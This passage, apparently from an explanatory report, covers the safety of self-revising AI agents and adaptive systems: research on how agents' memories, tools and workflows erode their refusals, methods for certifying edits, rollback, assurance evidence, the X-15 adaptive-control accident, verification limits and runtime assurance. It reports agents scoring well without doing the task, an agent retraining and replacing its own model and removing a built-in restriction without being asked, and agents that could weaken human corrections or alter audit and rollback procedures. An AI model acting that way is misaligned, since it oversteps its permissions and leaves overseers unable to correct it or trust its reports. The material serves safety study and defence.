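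The largest drop in refusals came from memory. SE-Agent, running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and stored the strategies it learned. Shao and colleagues then gave it 160 requests for malicious software. It refused 99.4 per cent without the stored strategies and 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests that produced working malicious code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor produced working malicious code. Its parameters stayed the same, so the change came from the added text. A test with equally long but irrelevant text would show whether the strategies or the longer input weakened the refusals.

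Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent has a record of past actions and their ratings, and must respond to a new request. In one, earlier patients had given high ratings for reassurance, and the agent suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. In over 60 per cent of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had earned good ratings before, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the record, none of the seven models made an unsafe choice. This is strong evidence that the record caused the unsafe choices, but the researchers had written the records themselves.

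A simulation of customer service showed how such a memory could form. The agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Each measurement used only ten test requests, so the timing of the change is clearer than its size.

For tools, the researchers gave an agent 25 pairs of similar tasks, each pair built around a different security weakness. The agent might first write a tool for unpacking archive files, then have to unpack an archive that could contain a malicious file path. Across the eight models tested, the share of unsafe results ranged from 56 to 76 per cent and averaged 65.5 per cent. The "over 76%" reported in the paper's introduction is the highest model's figure. In some cases the tool was faulty, and in others the agent used a sound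 tool without the necessary checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results and was also the safest model tested. It may have favoured its own work, although it led the next models by only one case.

The second tool result, a failure rate of nearly 93 per cent, comes from a test of whether agents reject dangerous software from the internet. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in 371 copies of popular projects and asked agents to turn each into a tool. The best of six models refused 7.3 per cent of the samples, so it failed on nearly 93 per cent, and the two worst refused one sample each.

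The workflow experiment used AFlow to improve an agent's programming score over 20 rounds. The resulting workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and chose the best. On the 160 requests for malicious software, however, refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The selection step tended to choose detailed answers, and a working malicious program is more detailed than a refusal or a harmless imitation. If each answer independently had a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals, leaving no other answer to select, only 4.8 per cent of the time (0.363³). This explains the fall only roughly, because three answers from one model to the same request are unlikely to be independent.

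### Partial repairs and possible causes

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for most of these problems.

| Repair | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safety training for a self-trained model | Safe responses | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Telling SE-Agent to treat memories as references, not rules | Refusals | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| The same instruction in the 40 written cases | Unsafe choices | 71.8% | 51.4% |
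| Telling Qwen3-235B to assess a project's safety first | Refusals of malicious projects | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Telling the selection step to consider safety | Refusals | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The repairs to the model, memory and workflow did not restore the original level of safety. The warning about external projects helped most, but the agent still accepted almost a third of the malicious samples. Developers would also need to know how many harmless projects an agent rejects because of such a warning.

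Shao and colleagues suggest three possible causes: safety training late in a model's development has only a shallow effect, agents rely too readily on their own experience and outside material, and repeated feedback strengthens a focus on completing tasks and pleasing users. The experiments fit these explanations but don't distinguish between them. The results rely heavily on constructed cases and automated judges, though a person also checked the 40 memory cases. The study tested models from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

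Later work supports the finding about memory. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents in a simulated household stored experiences only from harmless tasks. Researchers tested them every 20 steps and found that harmful requests succeeded much more often after the first few rounds. No model returned to its original level, and safety was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps. *MemEvoBench* (2026) started from a memory that researchers had written to look like the product of earlier self-revision. When they removed this memory, attacks succeeded much less often, and the overall pattern was similar with a more elaborate memory system. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a wider assessment of AI risks, includes tests of memory and tools modelled on those of Shao and colleagues.

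An unsafe change can also outlast the conditions that produced it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with hyperagents, which can edit the procedure they use to edit themselves. Some tasks involved websites with untrusted security certificates, and the meta agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of self-revision on a clean set of tasks.

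### Changes that nobody asked for

A system that revises itself can also score well on the test that guides its revisions without doing the task the test is meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues reported one such case in an agent produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine.

TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes a different kind of unrequested change, which the AI security company Irregular reported in September 2026. Irregular had a programming agent, running on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, maintain an application that gave wrong answers. It asked the agent to fix the problem and gave it full access to the system, but didn't mention training or replacing a model. The agent fine-tuned the model behind the application and deployed the new version, instead of correcting the application's code. Because the agent ran on the same model, it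 also replaced its own model.

The new model could reproduce some of the private-looking data that Irregular had planted in the training material. In another test, the agent's retraining removed a restriction that Irregular had built into the model. Irregular set up both situations deliberately in a secure environment, so they show that an agent can do this, but not how often agents do it in normal use. A safeguard that examines only changes labelled as self-revision could miss such a change, because the agent retrained the model during an ordinary repair.

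### Why a rising score is not enough

The simplest rule for accepting a change is to keep it if the score rises. Because scores are noisy, however, an edit that makes no difference will still raise the score almost half the time. A developer could require stronger evidence, so that a useless edit passes only 5 per cent of the time. But a self-revising agent proposes many edits. If it makes 20 useless ones, the chance that at least one passes is

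1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64 per cent. The accepted edit then becomes part of the version that proposes the next one.

Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer compares two equally good versions after each of ten equal batches of tasks, using an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level, and stops as soon as the difference looks significant. The chance of a false finding is then about 19 per cent, because random variation can produce a significant result at any of the ten checks.

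Even an accurately measured improvement may be an improvement in the wrong thing. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) states the general rule that evidence of capability is evidence of safety only if the evaluation also measures the relevant safety properties. Pu and colleagues cite work in which the scores used to accept changes rose while independently measured correctness fell. If an agent can revise its evaluation criteria, its score may rise only because the criteria have become easier to meet.

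### Tests that allow repeated looks

Anytime-valid tests limit false findings no matter how often someone checks the results or when they stop. One kind works like a series of bets against the assumption that a change is useless.

Suppose the old and new versions of an agent attempt the same randomly chosen tasks, and a developer counts only the tasks that exactly one of them solves. If the change is useless, the new version wins at most half of these. The developer starts with an evidence score *E* of 1, multiplies it by 1.4 after each win and by 0.6 after each loss. With equal chances of winning and losing, the average multiplier is 1, so a useless change gives *E* no tendency to grow. A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 then sets a limit:

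P(sup *E*ₜ ≥ 1/*α*) ≤ *α*

Here *E*ₜ is the score after *t* tasks, and sup *E*ₜ is the highest value it ever reaches (strictly, the smallest number it never exceeds). For *α* = 0.05, a useless change has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching a score of 20, even if the developer checks after every task and continues indefinitely. Nine wins in a row would be enough to accept a change, since 1.4⁹ is about 20.7. A new version that wins 70 per cent of these tasks in the long run would typically need about 36 of them to be accepted.

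This limit covers a single change. For a series, the developer must divide the permitted error among the changes. With 20 changes, each could have 0.25 per cent, for a total of at most 5. A series with no fixed end needs shares that keep shrinking. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses the following schedule for test number *k*:

*δ*ₖ = *δ*₀ / (*Zk* log²(*k* + 1))

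*δ*₀ is the total error allowed, and *Z* is a constant that makes the shares add up to *δ*₀ (about 3.39 with natural logarithms). If *δ*₀ is 5 per cent, the first test gets about 3.1 per cent, the second 0.61 per cent and the tenth 0.026 per cent. In the betting example, the tenth change would need a score of about 3,900, or roughly 100 tasks that only one version solves. Later changes therefore need more testing, even though they often bring smaller gains.

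### A certificate for each change

Sengupta's design keeps the language model frozen and allows changes only to the scaffold and to a small component that chooses among strategy instructions. Each round of self-revision produces a certificate that records the decision, the measurements behind it and the share of the error budget it used. An engineer can later read these certificates to see why the system accepted a change.

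To test an edit to the scaffold, the system runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with matching random settings. It then calculates

*B* = *C* − *εW*

*C* is a cautious lower estimate of the gain in reward, *W* measures how far the rewards of the two versions differ as a whole, and *ε* is an assumed sensitivity. The subtraction accounts for how a new version, once in use, changes the data on which the system will judge it. The system accepts the edit if *B* is no lower than a small negative tolerance, so a certified edit may make the agent slightly worse. If the evidence is too weak, the system keeps the old version, and it may go on rejecting edits indefinitely.

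The guarantees for the separate statistical tools come from published proofs. Sengupta does not prove that they still hold when the agent generates its own edits and data, and calls this an open conjecture. If an assumption behind a guarantee fails, the guarantee may still hold, but it is unproven in the new situation. The correction also depends on knowing a suitable value for *ε*. Everything else depends on the reward, which in Sengupta's programming experiments comes from running software tests, so a certificate would not reveal a new weakness that those tests miss.

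The experiments provide little evidence about the certificates for scaffold edits. On 52 problems from SWE-bench Verified, Sengupta's full set of methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with GLM 5.2, and from 29 to 34 with a GPT model. But these runs left out the test for scaffold edits because it took too long, and each result comes from a single run.

### Weighing repairs against losses

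A change that repairs failures may damage something that worked before. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, calculate how large the repair must be to outweigh the possible damage. "Harness" is another word for the scaffold. If *J* is the agent's average reward over all user tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

*J*(new) − *J*(old) ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*)*δ*

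Here *Z* is the old version's failure rate, not the constant in Sengupta's schedule. *L* is the improvement on failed tasks, multiplied by how often they occur, and *δ* is the largest average change the rule allows on tasks that used to succeed.

Suppose an agent fails 40 per cent of its tasks, and an edit raises the average reward on those tasks by 0.2. *L* is then 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. If *δ* is 0.05, the possible loss on the other 60 per cent is 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03, so the edit gains at least 0.05 overall. If the agent fails only 10 per cent of its tasks, the same edit gives an *L* of 0.02 against a possible loss of 0.045, so the formula no longer guarantees an overall gain, though the edit might still help.

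In practice, the developer has to estimate these quantities from a sample. The researchers' Two-Gate rule therefore accepts an edit only if, after allowing for measurement error, it brings at least a minimum improvement on failed tasks and no more than a maximum change on the others. Under the theory's assumptions, the probability of accepting an edit whose true gain is below the calculated minimum stays under a set limit. If the total error is suitably limited, the guaranteed gains from successive edits add up, even though each edit depends on earlier ones. The developer must collect new reference data after each accepted edit, because the new version fails on different tasks.

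The rule also can't approve further edits once the average reward reaches a certain level. That level is 0.935 if an agent fails 10 per cent of its tasks, *δ* is 0.05 and the combined measurement error is 0.02. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each edit's actual losses, instead of assuming the largest loss allowed, can raise this level.

This is a stronger guarantee than a higher score on failed tasks, but it concerns average reward. It depends on test tasks that represent real use and on a reward that measures what people want. An average can also hide rare but serious failures. If an edit makes an agent delete a customer's records in one task out of 10,000, and the reward for that task falls from 1 to 0, the average falls by only 0.0001, which a small improvement elsewhere would outweigh.

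### Comparing changes that look equally good

An evaluator that receives only a task score and the number of steps can't distinguish two changes that match on both. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated grid in which an agent must reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four versions of the agent's program all scored 50 points in five steps, but two of them moved the sushi. Changing the evaluator's pass mark can't separate them, because it receives the same score and step count for all four.

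DoppelVet gives the evaluator something to compare before the agent stores a change.

1. It searches for an alternative change that produces exactly the same scores but visibly different behaviour.
2. It runs both changes from the same starting state.
3. A language model compares the two records and estimates whether the proposed change is riskier. It does this twice, with the records in opposite orders, because the order can affect its judgement.
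4. The system accepts the change, rejects it or makes no decision, in which case the agent stays as it was. It makes no decision if the search finds no suitable alternative.

Duan and colleagues tested this on 464 starting programs in simulated grids, putting each through ten generations of self-revision. They switched off monitoring and rollback to measure the effect of the check alone. They counted a run as degraded if its safety score fell below the starting level at any point.

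| Check before storing a change | Runs that accepted a harmful change | Degraded runs | Runs still degraded at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores only | 47.41% | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| One model judges each change alone | 19.40% | 10.78% | 4.74% |
| Four critics judge each change alone | 12.72% | 6.68% | 3.88% |
| DoppelVet | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0% |

The final 0.43 per cent is two runs. DoppelVet also accepted about 90 per cent of the safe changes it considered, so it didn't achieve this result by rejecting nearly everything.

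The benefit was much smaller in simulated conversations with customers of a shop and an airline, where the changes were notes in an agent's memory. The agent attempted forbidden actions in 34 of 176 conversations when DoppelVet had chosen its notes, and in 40 of 176 when the original evaluator had, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers could search every possible program for a grid because the number is limited, but there is no complete list of possible notes.

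The only mathematical guarantee is the negative one about identical inputs. Whether the comparison identifies the harmful change depends on the language model. In the grid tests, comparison raised GPT-4.1's AUROC for detecting harmful changes from 0.493, no better than guessing, to 0.925. Claude Opus 5 already scored 0.994 without it and gained almost nothing. Duan and colleagues caution that preferring one change to another doesn't show that either is safe, since both may be harmful.

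### What rollback can undo

No check catches every harmful change, and no general procedure can predict how every possible program will behave, so developers also keep earlier versions to return to. MOSS restores the previous version of an assistant if the new one fails its first health checks. DoppelVet's full design saves the agent's state before each change, together with the evidence for accepting the change. If monitoring later detects a violation, the system restores the saved state and repeats its checks before the agent resumes work.

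Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of all self-revisions, saved versions with the known safe ones marked, and a rollback procedure that developers have tested. They also recommend human review of any attempt to change the agent's basic goals or safety limits. Pu and colleagues warn that an agent able to revise its own improvement process might also change the auditing or rollback procedures. It is therefore safer to keep those procedures where the agent cannot write to them.

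Choosing which version to restore is difficult when safety declines gradually. If each of 20 changes makes an agent slightly less careful, the version before the latest change is almost as unsafe as the current one. Developers need to test the safety of older versions to find a good one, and restoring it removes any useful changes made since then. The instruction to skip certificate checks in the hyperagent experiment would raise the same problem, because many later versions inherited it. According to Pu and colleagues, there is still little evidence on how well repairs last across successive versions.

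Rolling back an agent's files does not undo what the agent has already done. Suppose a customer-service agent handles 200 requests a day, and a new note in its memory leads it to grant unjustified refunds in 2 per cent of them. If the company takes ten days to notice, it can delete the note in seconds, but the agent has already paid out 40 refunds. Deleting the note would also leave any copies that other agents had stored. The company may be able to recover some of the money, but it could not recall private data that the agent had sent to a stranger. Shao and colleagues recommend that a person approve each such action beforehand.

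## Why test evidence expires when a system changes

Restoring an earlier version of an agent helps only if engineers have good reason to trust that version. An assurance claim sets out those reasons for a particular system, environment and requirement. Engineers might claim that the bridge drone, running software version 4 in winds of up to ten metres per second, comes within one metre of a bridge less than once in 1,000 flying hours. They would support this by testing version 4 in such winds. The tests would give no direct evidence about version 5 or about stronger winds.

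Civil aviation certification assumes that engineers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft electronics company, describes this assumption as a serious barrier to autonomous aircraft. For self-adaptive systems, Cheng and colleagues require the specified properties to hold before, during and after each adaptation. For example, an online shop that replaces its payment software while running must not lose a half-completed purchase.

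### What a clean record proves

Suppose the drone flies for *n* hours without a failure, and failures occur at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of such a clean record is

P(no failures) = exp(−*λn*)

This probability drops to 5 per cent when *λn* is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record would therefore occur less than 5 per cent of the time. Engineers then say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. For example, 3,000 hours without failure support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 hours. With one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so the same claim would need about 4,700 hours.

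The calculation assumes that the test hours resemble real use, which is not true for a language model that behaves better when it detects a test. It also assumes that the system stays the same throughout, so it does not hold for a system that learns in operation.

Even for a fixed system, testing can't establish very low failure rates. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take about 342 years.

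Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993 and showed that backup software doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose two programs each fail once in 1,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in a million hours. But if a tenth of the first program's failures also affect the second, perhaps because both use the same faulty sensor, both fail together once in 10,000 hours. Confirming the one-in-a-million figure by testing would take three million hours without a joint failure, so the backup doesn't make the claim easier to test.

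Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian statistics, a method of updating an initial belief with evidence. If an engineer starts with no preference among possible failure rates and then sees *n* failure-free hours, the probability of another *m* failure-free hours is *n*/(*n* + *m*). After 3,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 300 is 91 per cent, but the chance of another 3,000 is only 50 per cent.

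### Adding other evidence

Engineers usually know more than that, because they have reviewed the design and analysed the code. Conservative Bayesian methods, which Peter Bishop, Littlewood and others set out in 2011, let them use this knowledge without inventing a complete set of initial beliefs. The engineers state one belief they can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic set of initial beliefs consistent with it.

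Suppose they are confident to degree *θ*, before testing, that the failure rate is at most *ε*. They want to claim that it is at most *b*, a less demanding limit. After *n* clean hours, their confidence in the claim is at least

*θ* exp(−*εn*) / [*θ* exp(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*) exp(−*bn*)]

In the worst case, the good systems are exactly at *ε*, where a clean record supports them least, and the bad ones are just above *b*, where they are most likely to pass the test by luck. If the engineers start out 90 per cent confident that the rate is at most one in 10,000 hours, 830 clean hours make them 95 per cent confident that it is at most one in 1,000. Without the initial belief, they would need 3,000 clean hours.

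However, no amount of failure-free testing would raise their guaranteed confidence in the original figure of one in 10,000 above 90 per cent. In the worst case, the systems that miss this figure fail only slightly more often than it allows, and testing can hardly distinguish them from the systems that meet it. Claims of extremely low failure rates therefore still depend mainly on the arguments about the design.

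### Passing evidence to the next version

Now suppose the drone's software learns, and a new version replaces the old one every 100 hours. Thirty versions fly for a total of 3,000 hours without a failure. With 95 per cent confidence, their average failure rate is below one per 1,000 hours. But each version has flown for only 100 hours, which is enough to show, with the same confidence, only that its own failure rate is below three per 100 hours. Version 31 has no flight hours yet.

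Engineers could treat the update procedure as the thing under test, which makes the sample 30 versions instead of 3,000 hours. They could then conclude from the record that fewer than about 10 per cent of the versions it produces are bad, provided that any bad version would certainly have failed within its 100 hours and that the procedure works the same way every time. The second condition doesn't hold for an agent that can edit the procedure.

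To carry evidence from one version to the next, engineers need an argument about how the versions differ. In 2020, Littlewood, Strigini and two colleagues published a conservative Bayesian method for doing this when a system replaces an older one and is thought to be better. A simple bound shows why the argument matters. If engineers are 95 per cent confident that the old version meets its limit, and 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse, they can be at least 85 per cent confident that the new one meets the limit. Each further change with the same 90 per cent confidence lowers this minimum by another ten percentage points, so after ten changes the minimum is zero. Even if the doubts about each change are independent, confidence falls to 33 per cent after ten changes.

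A small change to one isolated component may justify much more than 90 per cent confidence that the system is no worse than before. Such confidence is harder to justify for an update that shifts thousands of parameters. The agents that became less likely to refuse harmful requests as they revised themselves show that the claim of "no worse" needs its own evidence.

A new version can also become harder to correct while still behaving acceptably. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that behavioural tests certify a self-modifying agent only as it was when tested. They describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections. If it edits its own update rule to cut the weight of corrections to a tenth, it may perform just as well in today's tests, but a correction will change it only a tenth as much. Their evidence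 is a small synthetic study, and they don't claim to have shown this in deployed agents. The loss of plasticity in neural networks, described earlier, makes the concern plausible.

### More configurations than tests

The number of configurations grows quickly in ordinary programs, as it did for the team of four drones. A program with 20 independent on/off choices has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible configurations.

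Engineers can find many faults with far fewer tests. Eight well-chosen configurations can cover all four combinations of every pair of choices. A fault that appears only when five choices have particular settings occurs in one configuration out of 32, so 95 random tests have about a 95 per cent chance of finding it. But if a fault requires a specific combination of all 20 choices, random testing is very unlikely to find it.

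These figures don't include switches between configurations. There are about 1.1 trillion possible switches, and one can fail even if both configurations work. This makes it difficult in practice to require properties to hold during adaptation.

However, Cheng and colleagues point out that many values that are open during development are known once the system is in use, which leaves less to analyse. If the present situation settles 15 of the 20 choices, only 32 configurations remain. This helps if the analysis finishes before the situation changes and the system can choose only among listed options.

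### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Learning, reorganisation and changes in the environment can also combine in ways that no separate test covers. In an invented example, each bridge drone must stay within one metre of its planned path, and in tests none strays more than half a metre. Air from a drone's rotors disturbs any other drone within three metres. The software that organises the team therefore sets neighbouring paths four metres apart, which leaves a gap of at least three metres if the drones stray no further than they did in tests.

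The drones then learn to brake later, which saves energy but lets them stray up to 0.8 metres from their paths. They still meet their own requirement, and the team software still sets the paths four metres apart, but the gap between two drones can now shrink to 2.4 metres. On a gusty day, one drone enters another's disturbed air and both drift further off course. Testing only the learning or only the team software would not reveal the problem.

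The mistake was to rely on measured behaviour that nobody had guaranteed. If the team software had used the one-metre limit, it would have set the paths five metres apart. Engineers can prevent such failures by writing down what each part assumes about the others and what it guarantees. This works only if they think of the relevant assumption, and the effect of the rotors is easy to overlook.

### The X-15 accident of November 1967

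The X-15 was a rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA used for research at very high speeds and altitudes. The third of the three aircraft had an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96. On 15 November 1967 this aircraft broke up on its 65th flight, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only loss of crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

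The MH-96, the X-15's adaptive flight control system, adjusted its own gain, which sets how strongly the controls respond to an error. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the system raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then kept the oscillation below a preset size. It could do this without measuring airspeed and without its designers knowing the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately in advance. The aircraft responded almost uniformly across very different flight conditions, with the greatest improvement during return to the atmosphere. But the gain sometimes rose above the stable level in flight, which made the aircraft's motions grow.

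The X-15's control surfaces had little effect in thin air and much more in denser air, so a gain that worked at high altitude could make errors grow during the descent if it wasn't reduced in time. The sensor network's controller became unstable for a similar reason when each unit of power had five times the expected effect.

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights for a computer and the instruments came on. Adams switched his main attitude display to a rarely used mode. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the nose began to drift right. Ground controllers had no display of the aircraft's heading and told him he was in good shape. By then the aircraft had passed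 its peak of 266,000 feet, and it soon entered a spin at five times the speed of sound.

The aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. NASA's *Michael J. Adams* states that the pilot still had a good chance of recovering and landing. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The oscillation kept the system from adjusting to the denser air, and after 17 more seconds the aircraft began to break up.

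| Cause | Part in the accident |
|---|---|
| Electrical | The wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's computers and controls |
| Display | One instrument had two modes, and Adams probably read it as if it were in the other |
| Ground control | Controllers saw signs of malfunction but did not end the mission |
| Pilot | Adams did not correct the drift, and left the MH-96 on when he switched to direct control of the thrusters |
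| Adaptive control | The oscillation produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft |

The accident board blamed the loss of heading on distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues give more weight to the electrical fault and to ground control. They found no evidence that disorientation impaired Adams during the climb or the experiments. Both accounts attribute the final break-up to the MH-96. The adaptive system didn't start the emergency, but it made a possibly recoverable situation fatal. Barshi and colleagues think that switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation.

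The aircraft's earlier record gave little assurance against this. By the 3/*n* rule, 64 flights without a loss show only that the loss rate was below about one in 21 flights. The other two X-15s had flown many more times, but with different control systems, so their flights can't simply be added to the total. The 65th flight also had a new configuration, because the experiment in the wingtip had never run at high altitude. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment because they didn't consider it critical to flight, but its fault affected the displays, the pilot's workload and the controls together.

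### What Rice's theorem rules out

Testing covers only some cases. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can examine a program and prove what it will do in all cases, if the procedure has to work for every program. His theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

No checker can always determine correctly whether a program will ever send a "delete" command. If one could, it could also determine whether any program *Q* that can't send this command will finish. It could check a new program that runs *Q* and then sends the command, because the new program sends it exactly when *Q* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will finish.

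The theorem still allows engineers to verify a particular program, or to build a checker that is never wrong but sometimes returns "unknown". It does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. An update rule *Φ* turns program *x* into its next version, *Φ*(*x*). The question is whether the update preserves the program's status, so that *x* and *Φ*(*x*) are both safe or both unsafe. The proof requires three conditions:

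- The behaviour of the new version depends only on the behaviour of the old one, and not on how its code is written.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe and remains unsafe after the update.
- At least one safe program becomes unsafe.

Keeping the same status is then a property of behaviour that some but not all programs have. Rice's theorem therefore implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has this property.

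Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a system known to be safe now will be safe in its next version, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update removes its answers for all inputs except zero. The update therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right about safe programs. The theorem still holds here, but only because no algorithm can tell which programs are safe to begin with.

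The conclusion does hold for some other update rules. Suppose a safe program's answer to input zero is the code of a second program. The first program's next version answers each input *y* unless the second program finishes within *y* steps. Predicting whether the next version is safe means determining whether the second program ever finishes, which is Turing's problem again. So there are forms of self-modification whose safety no algorithm can predict, but the paper doesn't show that all unrestricted self-modification is like this.

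The paper also proves that no check is reliable for all self-modifying systems if it only tests a finite set of inputs and accepts a system when all the results are correct. For any such check, some self-modifying system passes at every stage and is unsafe at every stage. The proof builds a system that behaves correctly only on the tested inputs. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that such a system is unlikely to arise by accident. The result also doesn't apply to a checker that reasons about code. For example, an engineer can prove that a program which always returns zero never returns a negative number, without running it.

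### Changes that can be verified

Engineers can avoid these limits by restricting what may change. Suppose the drone can rewrite its route planner at any time, but a fixed filter that it cannot alter blocks every command to fly within one metre of a bridge. If engineers verify the filter once, the guarantee about commands still holds after every rewrite of the planner. This contradicts the paper's claim that lasting certification is possible only after a system's behaviour stops changing, unless the claim is limited to systems that can rewrite everything. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such filters are useful but regards them as a sacrifice of generality, although the sacrifice is small for a drone that inspects bridges.

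A fixed system with finite memory can also be checked exhaustively in principle. Twenty bits of memory have about a million states, which a computer can check quickly, but 300 bits have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical verification therefore depends on finding structure that lets a program rule out many states at once, and some problems have no known structure like this. Gumbau Mezquita adds that no algorithm can certify behaviour across finite machines of every size. Engineers who know the drone's hardware don't need such a certificate, though they might need one for software that can copy itself to other computers.

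Even when changes are restricted, the proof may not cover what goes wrong. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), simulated the X-15 with a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of control on one side of the tail. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading and spun, and the control system oscillated, much as in the accident. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre. The new controller's stability proof covers an unknown loss of control effectiveness and control surfaces that reach known limits.

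Dydek and colleagues conclude that all the programme's flights would have been safe with such a controller, but this goes further than their evidence. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin, and did not include the misread display or the decisions on the ground. A controller with proven stability might have prevented the final oscillation, but the proof would not have covered an untested experiment that disrupted the pilot's instruments.

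## Limits enforced while the system runs

The fixed filter on the drone's route planner is an example of runtime assurance, in which a small, verified component limits what a more complex one can do while the system runs. The complex component may be a neural network, a program that rewrites itself, or a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce the method.

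As with the drone's filter, the verification still holds when the complex component changes, so the method is attractive for systems that learn in operation. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the complex component.

### The Simplex design

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance. Simplex's original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

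The design pairs an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified with a simpler fallback controller. Engineers have verified that the fallback keeps the machine safe when it starts within a known range of conditions. A runtime monitor switches control between the two, repeating the following steps many times a second.

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the machine's state after one cycle of carrying out that command.
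3. It checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the machine within its limits from that state.
4. If so, the machine carries out the command. If not, the fallback controller takes over.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller before the machine breaks a limit. A vehicle five metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no limit, and recoverable if the fallback controller can also prevent any later violation. The monitor is meant to keep the machine in recoverable states.

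Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, which leaves the monitor little to compute during operation. For a complicated machine, this calculation may be infeasible or may identify only a small part of those states. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre during operation, as Auto GCAS does when it compares a predicted pull-up with a map of the terrain. Simulation copes better with changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

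### When a vehicle must switch

For a vehicle that brakes in front of an obstacle, the switching rule is simple. If *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the braking deceleration, the vehicle needs a clear distance of

*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, travels 2 metres during the delay and 10 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore switch to braking while at least 12 metres are clear. At twice the speed, the vehicle would need 44 metres, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

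If the monitor checks ten times a second and compares only the current distance with 12 metres, it may measure 12.9 metres clear at one check and 11.9 at the next. With the prediction in step 2, which looks one cycle ahead, it can switch at the first of these checks.

The guarantee also depends on the brakes being as strong as the engineers assumed. The table below shows what happens if the monitor switches at 12 metres but the brakes are weaker.

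| Actual braking | Distance needed | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 12 m | 0 |
| 4 m/s² | 14.5 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 18.7 m | 6.3 m/s |
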